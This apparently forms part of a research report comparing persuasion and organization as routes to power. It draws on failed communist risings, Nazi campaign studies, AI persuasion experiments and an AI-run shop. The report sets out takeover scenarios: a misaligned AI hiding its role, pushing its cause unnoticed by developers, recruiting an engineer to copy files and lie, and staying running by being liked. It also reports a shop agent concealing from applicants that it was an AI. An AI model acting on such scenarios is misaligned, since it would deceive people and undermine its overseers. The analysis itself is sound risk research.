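The Bolshevik victory convinced communists in other countries that they could do the same. In 1920 the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-based association of communist parties, required its member parties to centralize and keep "iron discipline". Parties in Germany, Bulgaria and Estonia tried to seize power between 1921 and 1924, and all three failed.

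### Three failed risings

The German party was by far the largest of the three, with at least 350,000 members at the start of 1921. In March the authorities sent police into the mining districts of Prussian Saxony, in central Germany, where the communists were strong. The party's leaders, urged on by Comintern envoys, called for a general strike and armed resistance across the country. Workers in the region fought for more than a week, but at most a few hundred thousand of the country's many millions of workers went on strike. In some places communists fought other workers to keep them out of the factories. The strike call was also badly timed, since it came just before the Easter weekend, when many factories were about to close anyway.

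Well over a hundred people died, and the party lost about half its members within months. Paul Levi, who had led the party until February, publicly condemned the rising, and the party expelled him. The Bolsheviks had been more lenient in October 1917, when they kept Kamenev and Zinoviev even though both had publicly opposed the insurrection.

Bulgaria's Communist Party had nearly 40,000 members and had won about a fifth of the vote in April 1923. In June, army officers overthrew the government of the Agrarian Union, a peasant party with far more support. The communist leaders saw this as a quarrel between two enemies and told their members to stay out. Communists in the town of Pleven had already started fighting the officers, but they obeyed the order to stop. The Comintern objected to this neutrality, and the party agreed to stage its own rising in September. By then the Agrarians had lost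 their leader and much of their organization. The police arrested about 2,000 communists on 12 September, and some districts rose days before the agreed date. In Sofia, the capital, the police caught the organizers before they could begin. The rebels held parts of the north-west for a few days before the army crushed them.

The Estonian rising, on 1 December 1924, was much smaller. The party planned to use about 400 fighters in Tallinn, the capital, but only 200 to 300 turned up. Before dawn they attacked barracks, government buildings, the railway stations and the post office. They expected soldiers and workers to join them, but few did, partly because the organizers had kept the plan secret from almost everyone. The army put down the rising within hours.

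In all three countries most soldiers and police kept obeying the government, whereas the Petrograd garrison had abandoned Kerensky before the fighting began. Party discipline didn't make up for this, and in Bulgaria it did harm, because a less obedient party might have joined the Agrarians in June, when it still had them as an ally.

People who think organization matters most could reply that these risings were badly organized. They were in Germany and Bulgaria, where districts acted at different times. The reply fits Tallinn less well, because the attacks there started almost together and the rising still failed fastest. But it was also the smallest, so the comparison doesn't show that coordination was useless.

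### Why the winners aren't enough

Studying only successful parties has the same drawback as studying only successful dictators, and it can make a useful trait look unimportant. Suppose 20 disciplined parties and 200 loosely run ones try to take power, and two of the disciplined parties and four of the others succeed. The success rate is 10% for disciplined parties and 2% for the rest, but someone who studied only the six winners could wrongly conclude that discipline is unimportant, because most of them were loosely run.

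Now suppose the numbers are reversed, with 200 disciplined parties producing four winners and 20 loosely run ones producing two. Most winners are now disciplined, but disciplined parties win only 2% of the time, compared with 10% for loosely run ones. A list of winners can therefore mislead in either direction, and finding out which requires counting the attempts of each kind.

Nobody has a full list of attempts for the years after 1917. Dozens of parties joined the Comintern, and before the Second World War none of them won national power and kept it without Soviet troops. This is only weak evidence against the claim that Lenin's method explains 1917, because most of these parties never attempted a rising and many worked under police repression that would have defeated almost any party. The three risings of 1921 to 1924 can't be used to estimate a success rate either, because they were chosen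 as examples of failure. They do show that a party could adopt Lenin's rules, have tens or hundreds of thousands of members, and still lose badly.

A better test would compare places or people that were exposed to different amounts of persuasion or organization but are otherwise alike. Germany between 1925 and 1933 suits this test unusually well, because the Nazi Party left detailed records and faced frequent elections. After his coup attempt in Munich failed in November 1923, Hitler had decided that the party would have to win votes instead.

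### Speeches, visits and broadcasts

Hitler's reputation as a speaker makes him an obvious example for people who think persuasion matters more. Many German states were worried enough to ban him from speaking in public, and Bavaria lifted its ban only in March 1927. Over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million. The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

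*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether Hitler's speeches caused the rise by comparing changes in the vote between counties he visited and similar counties he didn't. The study used about 1,000 counties and counted a county as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech. Hitler didn't choose his venues at random, so the study first estimated how likely he was to visit each county. The estimate took account of the number of voters, earlier election results, local party membership, the distance to an airfield and visits by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. The study then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get a visit.

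Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters, and hardly any were statistically significant. Larger crowds and repeated visits made no clear difference. Between the 1928 and 1930 elections, turnout rose by 2.4 points less in visited places than in similar unvisited ones, which apparently hurt the communists. Selb and Munzert link this to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, which would mean that intimidation caused it more than oratory did.

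They found one clear exception, the presidential runoff of April 1932. The government limited the campaign to six days, and President Hindenburg, Hitler's main opponent, made no appearances. Hitler travelled by aeroplane and spoke at 21 events. IFLScience, a science news site, puts his gain at one to two percentage points in the areas where he spoke, but he still lost by a wide margin.

This is good evidence that a visit from Hitler usually won few extra votes nearby, but much weaker evidence about the effect of his message as a whole. Suppose the Nazi share rose from 3% to 18% in a county he visited and from 3% to 17% in a similar county he didn't. By this method, the visit added one point, and the other fourteen are unexplained. Some of those fourteen could come from years of hearing about Hitler from neighbours, newspapers and other Nazi speakers, and some from unemployment. Selb and Munzert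 think national publicity had a limited reach, because the press was mostly local and the party's own paper sold few copies. Their records were also too sparse to show whether a speech brought in members in the following weeks, and they didn't measure donations. A speech that won no votes could still have persuaded a few people to give the party their time and money.

Experiments avoid the problem that speakers choose their venues. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments from the United States, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign randomly chose which voters to visit, call or write to, and researchers later compared those voters' choices with everyone else's. The best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Contact months before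 the vote sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and in votes on single issues, where people can't simply follow their party. They also did better when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign took care to find voters who would object to them.

Canvassers are more successful at getting people to vote at all. Other field experiments have found that a doorstep conversation can raise turnout by several percentage points. The visit mostly gets people to act on a preference they already have. This is closer to organization than to persuasion as defined here, although the canvasser still has to convince them that voting is worth the trouble.

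The American experiments have the strongest design of this evidence, but they cover a situation far from a bid for power. Most voters in a general election already have a party, hear from both sides, and talk to a canvasser for a few minutes. The experiments can't show what happens when someone talks to the same trusted source every day for a year, or when the listener is a general deciding whether to obey an order.

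German radio came closer to steady, one-sided persuasion. Before 1929 it carried almost no politics. From then until Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the government used it to promote its own views and allowed Nazi politicians on the air only four times. In the five-week election campaign that followed, they appeared 28 times, and Hitler himself spoke 16 times.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these sudden changes as a natural experiment. They calculated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters, then compared how the Nazi vote changed where reception was better and worse. They estimate that without radio, the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, but only 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The 2.9-point difference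 in March 1933 is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

Places with good reception tended to be richer and more urban, so they might have voted differently anyway. Adena and colleagues therefore tested whether reception predicted political outcomes from before radio carried political news, and it didn't. The Nazis also arrested communist leaders and attacked opponents' meetings before the March election. That probably helped them nationally, but it would distort the radio estimate only if repression differed between places with good and bad reception.

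The effect of later broadcasts depended on what listeners already believed. Nazi propaganda against Jews was followed by more denunciations in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, but by fewer in towns without one. Broadcasts can also coordinate people without changing their minds, by signalling that nobody will punish a certain act. Adena and colleagues point out that such a signal wouldn't have made anyone less likely to denounce Jews, so at least part of the effect must have come from persuasion, whether it worked or backfired.

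Radio therefore seems to have changed more votes than Hitler's visits did, but he gained control of it only after he took office. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932, the last election before his appointment. Hitler became chancellor because a few men around Hindenburg, including the former chancellor Franz von Papen, thought they could use and contain him. None of these studies measures how Hitler dealt with those men, although that may have been his most important persuasion. His success with them gives some support to the argument that an AI could gain power by winning over a few leaders. But they took Hitler seriously because he led the largest party in the country, which had taken years to build.

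### Joining through clubs

The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members by January 1933. Besides voting for it, they paid dues, campaigned, and filled a paramilitary force larger than the army, which the Treaty of Versailles had limited to 100,000 men. Explaining the party's rise therefore requires knowing why people joined at least as much as why they voted for it.

Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, looked at whether the Nazi Party grew faster in towns with more clubs. From old city directories for 229 towns, they counted 22,127 associations, such as choirs, gymnastics clubs, animal breeders' societies and veterans' groups, leaving out political and religious ones. They then matched the counts to a sample of party membership cards.

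Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi Party in towns with an above-average number of clubs for their size, compared with about 28 in other towns. The link remained after adjustments for population, religion and the share of manual workers. It held for chess and hiking clubs as well as military ones, so an attraction to military life doesn't fully explain it. Clubs mattered most in the party's early years, when few people knew a member. By the 1930s many had a friend or relative in the party, and the number of clubs in a town was a weaker predictor of how many people joined.

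The Nazis might have done well in these towns for some other reason that also produced clubs. To test this, Satyanath and colleagues used records of gymnasts and singers from the 1860s, when such clubs tended to be liberal. Towns where these clubs had been popular still had more clubs in the 1920s, and the party grew faster there too. This makes a hidden cause less likely but doesn't rule one out. When they compared only towns within the same German state, the link was about half as strong. Their data also covered only towns whose directories had survived.

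The result favours organization less than it first seems to, even though clubs are organizations. A choir didn't give its members jobs to do for the Nazi Party or check whether they had done them. It gave party members regular contact with people who trusted them, which made it easier to persuade those people. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. After he joined the party in 1929, he used his position in the clubs to win over many others. Trust between colleagues could have a similar effect. Another man had thought the Nazis were criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders.

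The party then organized that persuasion. Bernhard Rust, its regional leader in Hannover, told branch leaders to look at each member's relatives and colleagues and to "set them suitable canvassing tasks". This is tasking in the sense used here, except that the task was to change someone's mind. The party would have reached fewer people without assigning these tasks, and the tasks would have achieved little if its members had been unconvincing. The figures on clubs can't be used to separate the effect of organization from that of persuasion.

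Politics affected how much clubs helped the Nazi Party grow. In states outside Prussia, the link between clubs and party growth was strong where governments were unstable and disappeared where they were stable. The link was weak in Prussia, which a democratic coalition governed for over a decade. Prussia also banned party uniforms and many demonstrations, and for a time stopped Hitler from speaking. Clubs were much less useful to the party there, perhaps because people trusted their government more or because the police made recruiting harder.

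### Crowds that couldn't decide

Recent protest movements have had the opposite problem to the Tallinn rebels, with many willing people and little ability to direct them. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that social media lets movements gather huge crowds before they have learned to make decisions together. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington, a civil rights march, spent months arranging buses, money and loudspeakers. By the time people marched, they had settled many disputes and knew whom they could rely on. A modern protest can reach a similar size within days, so a government can infer much less from its size about what the protesters can do next.

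One of Tufekci's main examples is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began as a protest against plans to build on the park. When the government offered talks, the protesters had nobody with the authority to speak for them and no agreed way to accept or reject an offer. They held long discussions but couldn't agree on what to do, and the police cleared the park. Tufekci calls this problem "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first brought people together because it can't agree on another.

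These movements could organize some things well. During clashes in Cairo in late 2011, four young Egyptians used Twitter, phones and spreadsheets to keep ten field hospitals supplied. Matching requests to donors and sending supplies where doctors needed them took skilled tasking and coordination, but everyone agreed that the wounded needed medical supplies. Deciding whether to leave a park in return for a promise was harder, because the protesters wanted different things and many of them distrusted leaders on principle.

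An AI that led a movement could make such decisions quickly, but people might not accept them. Protesters who rejected human leaders might reject an AI too, unless it hid its role or earned their trust first. Tufekci recognizes that having no leaders also helps a movement, because the police can't stop it by arresting a few people.

Tufekci chose her cases because they were revealing, so they can't show how often leaderless movements fail. One such movement, in Egypt, helped bring down President Hosni Mubarak in 18 days in early 2011, once the army decided not to save him. But power then went to organized groups. The Muslim Brotherhood, which had spent decades building a network of members, won the parliamentary and presidential elections, and in 2013 the army removed it. As in Russia in 1917, replacing the government took different abilities from toppling it.

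### What favours each ability

Persuasion seems to work best when nobody argues against it. Hitler's speeches had their clearest effect in a six-day campaign against an opponent who stayed at home, and Nazi radio worked after the party had silenced its rivals. Persuasion is harder in an ordinary election because each side's efforts tend to cancel out the other's. It may be easier in a private conversation, since opponents don't know which claims to answer. People also seem easier to persuade when they know the speaker or when the message fits what they already half believe.

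The number of people who have to change their minds matters too. Moving a national vote by three points required control of every radio station in Germany, whereas Hitler's appointment depended on a handful of men. But a small audience helps only if its members can deliver what the persuader wants. Communists who had won over every officer in a single Tallinn barracks would still have had to deal with the other barracks.

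Organization seems to help most when many people already want the same thing and are waiting for someone to tell them what to do. Canvassers get supporters to the polls more easily than they convert opponents, and Cairo's field hospitals had more donors than they could have managed without coordinators. Organization is also especially useful just after a government falls, when several groups could take over and the first to act together has an advantage. It helps less when people disagree about the goal, because someone must first settle the disagreement or impose a decision.

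A strong government limits what a group can gain by either organizing or persuading people. Local clubs helped the Nazis less in stable German states, and loyal troops defeated both a German party with hundreds of thousands of members and an Estonian one with a few hundred fighters. If soldiers and police keep obeying orders, a group that can't defeat them has to win some of them over or wait for a crisis to weaken their loyalty.

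## How far AI persuasion leads people to act

Human campaigners rarely change how people vote in a general election, but they usually get only a few minutes with each voter. An AI could hold a longer private conversation with everyone and answer each objection with facts. Since 2024, researchers have tested how persuasive such conversations are with tens of thousands of people. Most tests measured opinions just after a conversation, but an AI seeking power would need people to act, sometimes for years and at some risk to themselves.

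### Catching up with human persuaders

Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) describes two early results. In a 2024 study, an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by answering the specific evidence each person gave. In a study from May 2025, people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, sex, job and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

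Those human debaters were ordinary members of the public. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants. Nearly 5,000 Americans read short messages about vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportation. On average, GPT-4's messages moved opinion two to three points further on a 100-point scale than the consultants' did.

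Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, then led a much larger study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training in persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% improvement would, for example, turn a 10-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 15 points. Making the model larger or giving it personal details about the listener helped less. The successful methods worked mainly by getting the model to supply more information.

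Other researchers tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in ten people in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, pointed out that saying how you would vote isn't the same as voting.

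### AI against champion debaters

The hardest test so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

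The best human persuaders in most groups could win £1,000, and many also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI. One group had qualified through a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group were debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters also chose which policies everyone would argue about. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

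| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
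| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points. Someone who would otherwise have rated a policy at 45 might have rated it at 58, though many listeners would have moved much less or much more. The figure is a change in ratings, not the percentage of listeners who changed sides.

No individual human clearly beat the AI. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. The AI was ahead on all ten policies, and its lead was larger among listeners who started out less favourable to the policy it defended.

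### Why the AI won

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. It also showed what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

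Shortening and slowing the AI's replies made much more difference. Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore held some of the AI's messages to an average of about 51 words and 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters.

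The restricted AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated its arguments much weaker and said they had learned much less, but their enjoyment fell only about half as much. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, which supports the explanation that the AI won by giving people more information, faster. The experiment doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because it restricted both at once.

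There may be a limit to how much an AI can persuade people by giving them more information. Persuasion rose roughly logarithmically with the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. On the same curve, another four points would take more than 110 claims, which few people would read or listen to in full.

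The advantage might also shrink in a spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150. The test may have slowed them down further, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or begin typing before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. An adviser whom a president has known for twenty years might do better against an AI than a debating champion did in a text chat.

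### Donations and signatures

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to raise donations for Save the Children. The firm's canvassers had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. After about ten minutes of conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

People who had talked to the AI gave 17.2p more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more, so Hackenburg and colleagues call the AI nearly three times as effective. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more on average. In a revised version of the paper, the increases are 21.3p for the AI and 6.6p for the canvassers.

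The "three times" figure is much less certain than it sounds, because the margin of error for the canvassers' gain ran from nothing to almost 13p. A safer claim is that the AI raised about 11p more per person. The result also concerns small change the listeners had just received, and someone who gives away 20p of a bonus might not give £20 of her wages.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

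The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. One experiment compared only 15 kinds of conversation and the other only eight, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. Even so, the AI's lead over the debaters in changing opinions may be weak evidence of how well it could get people to act.

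Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. Getting supporters to sign, like getting them to vote, is closer to organization than to persuasion. But people can sign without coordinating with anyone else, so these experiments don't show that an AI could organize a strike.

One task in the first petition experiment required some effort. Participants could click on a screen up to 100 times, and each click earned 3p for the cause. The AI got people to click only 2.3 more times on average, and excluding the petition on child poverty made the effect too small to distinguish from chance. The task was dull but not dangerous, and it is the closest thing to work in these studies.

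### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 19 models, conducted with participants in Britain, about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month, according to Vanguard. In the American election study, about a third remained after some 41 days, according to notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. That is unusually long-lasting for political persuasion, since the effect of ordinary campaign contact has often faded by election day.

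In a longer follow-up in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their four experiments to answer the questions again, for most people five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People in the donation experiment received a new £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much of it they gave. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

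An AI could talk to someone every day and renew the effect of a conversation before it faded. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect, only maintain it, or start to annoy people. Fading wouldn't matter if the AI needed only one act soon after a conversation, such as a vote the next morning.

### What happens to accuracy

In the 2025 study of 19 models, the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to focus on facts, according to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column. Models with those instructions made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation, so nine or ten would be wrong at 62% accuracy. Rand told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out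 of good evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

A persuasive AI can be accurate, though. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A model that can draw on more true facts can presumably argue for longer before it has to invent claims.

False claims would be a bigger problem for an AI seeking lasting influence than for one seeking a single signature. Someone who talks to the AI only once may never learn that a claim was false, but a politician who consults it every day will eventually repeat a false claim to someone who knows better, and after that she may check everything it tells her.

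### Getting people to talk

Participants in these experiments earned about £12 an hour, but most persuasion outside a laboratory is aimed at people who aren't paid to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Paid experiments mostly measure whether people accept a message once they have received it.

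In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic consulting firm says the firm sent over 3 million text messages for the American midterm elections of November 2026. These led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or a little more than one for every hundred texts. If one in 25 of those voters then changed how they meant to vote, as in the American experiment, the firm would have gained about 1,400 votes, or one for every 2,100 texts. The real number is probably lower, because people who reply to a campaign often support it already.

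Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, are sceptical about AI's effect on elections. But an article on Brewminate quotes Altay as saying that the effects in the election studies were much bigger than those of ordinary campaigns and more like those of experts talking to people one on one. The more serious doubt is therefore about how many people AI persuasion would reach.

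An AI that people already used would have less trouble reaching an audience. According to Investor.bg, about 900 million people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, every week, and they start the conversations themselves. A misaligned AI in such a product would still have to bring up its cause while people were asking about things like recipes or homework, without its developers noticing.

### People who campaign for a chatbot

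None of these experiments asked participants to do anything difficult or sustained. The closest evidence on that kind of action comes from people who have grown attached to a chatbot.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, an older model whose warm style many users liked, from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had first removed the model when it released GPT-5 in 2025, but brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its manner. The 2026 announcement revived a petition from April 2025. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported over 13,000 signatures, and Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o* later reported roughly 21,900. Some supporters also threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

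The #keep4o campaign included some sustained work. Its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) describes a global coalition of users and developers and accuses OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". Supporters also sorted thousands of posts by the reasons people gave for keeping the model and addressed the results to OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. In that analysis, Xu (2026) reports that the most common reason was a trusted relationship, given in 4,951 posts (36%).

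Tens of thousands of people probably signed something in support of keeping GPT-4o, but there is no good estimate of how many did more than that. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of daily users still chose the model. If about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, that was at most 900,000 people, and probably far fewer, since not everyone uses it daily. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* had 1,196 signatures and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* had 513, but signatures on different petitions can't simply be added together because many of the same people may have signed more than one. Xu's analysis comes from the campaign's own side and counts posts, not people.

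The campaign also differs from service to an AI because its supporters wanted to keep a product they enjoyed, much as viewers campaign to save a cancelled television series. There is no public evidence that GPT-4o planned or directed the campaign. Still, OpenAI's first reversal shows that users' attachment can affect whether a company switches a model off. This somewhat supports the idea that an AI could protect itself by being liked, at least when keeping it running costs the company little and nobody thinks it is dangerous.

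Some users have gone further and acted on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character that develops over long conversations. They have posted its writings online, along with prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. This looks more like recruitment, because the users spread something for the AI's apparent benefit. But the evidence is mostly public posts that other people have collected. Nobody has a reliable count of the users involved, and the posts can't show how long they kept it up or how many were playing a game.

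### From one act to a year of service

A security engineer who helped a misaligned AI would have to do much more than sign a petition. She might have to copy files and lie to colleagues repeatedly, knowing that she could lose her job or go to prison. No ethics committee would let researchers test whether an AI could persuade someone to do that.

Reliability matters more as the number of acts grows. If a recruit had a 95% chance of doing each weekly job, and the chances were independent, she would have only a 7% chance of doing all of them for a year. An AI that inspired a burst of enthusiasm in its recruits would have to keep renewing it, or use pay and supervision to keep them working when their enthusiasm faded.

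Researchers have shown that AI can change opinions more than expert humans can in a short text conversation, and that it can get people to do things that take little effort immediately afterwards. They haven't shown that an AI can deliberately win someone's lasting commitment, although the GPT-4o campaign suggests that some attachment forms without anyone planning it. So experiments have measured the ability an AI would need to collect thousands of signatures by Friday, but not the ability it would need to get one engineer to keep a secret for a year.

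## How well AI directs human workers

Researchers have tested AI's ability to organize people much less than its ability to persuade them. Most of the evidence on organizing comes from ordinary workplaces, where software has managed people for more than a decade, and from a few small trials in 2025 and 2026 in which AI agents hired or directed people.

### Software as a boss

Algorithmic management means using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. A ride-hailing app does all three when it offers a driver a trip, tracks her car and suspends her account if her ratings fall. An OECD survey of over 6,000 managers in six countries, published in 2025, found that about 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition was broad enough to include firms that only used software to plan shifts.

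The survey suggests that software can already assign and monitor work for huge numbers of people. But human owners choose the software's goals, and it operates inside companies that can pay, sue and dismiss people. A misaligned AI might have the software but lack a company with those powers.

Software that manages workers can be strict. In 2019 The Verge published documents in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each warehouse worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, though supervisors could overrule it. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year.

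Workers have fooled software that directs or monitors them. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington turned off their apps at the same time, so the software registered a shortage and raised fares. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to a pickup point, which made the drivers appear closest and got them more orders. In 2024, the bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity.

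The software in these cases measured something easy to record, such as a phone's position, instead of what its owners cared about. An AI that judged physical work from photographs would have the same weakness. The airport drivers also show that workers can coordinate against whoever manages them.

### An AI shopkeeper

Unlike older software, an AI that can hold a conversation could interview an applicant or ask a driver why she is late. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, tested one called Luna at a shop in San Francisco in 2026. The startup signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open the shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

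Hiring went fairly smoothly. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each. Luna turned down computer science and physics students who had no retail experience, offered some applicants a job after a single call, and hired two full-time workers.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that saying so in a job advert would "likely deter good applicants". A misaligned AI might also hire people for ordinary jobs without telling them who was hiring them. But Luna's staff signed contracts with Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay, so they never had to decide whether to trust an AI to pay them.

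Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI in charge advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. One of the lab's founders says the café has passed a Swedish labour inspection. Neither business shows whether a human manager would have hired better people.

A larger experiment suggests that AI can interview about as well as people. In a 2025 paper, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported randomly assigning some 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job a month later. But human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and interviewing is only a small part of managing people.

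Luna had more trouble running the shop from day to day. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale.

The human staff made up for some of this. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described them greeting customers and restocking the shelves while Luna handled prices and suppliers. But the shop routed every decision through Luna, so the staff couldn't always act when it was offline. When two doctors tried to buy mugs during an outage in June, the employee on duty wasn't authorized to accept cash or cards. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

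Luna monitored its staff through security cameras. According to Claw Times, a website that relayed reports from NBC and Business Insider, Luna tightened the rule on phone use after looking at camera stills. By its own account, it also changed work schedules without asking a human first. In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna added that it could technically dismiss people but "wouldn't do it lightly".

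### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring anyone, but lost track of it. The handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness.

The Japanese site TechFeed, summarizing an article in The Decoder, gives the most detailed account of what Luna missed. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. On one day when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The employee also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but took no action that affected the employee's contract.

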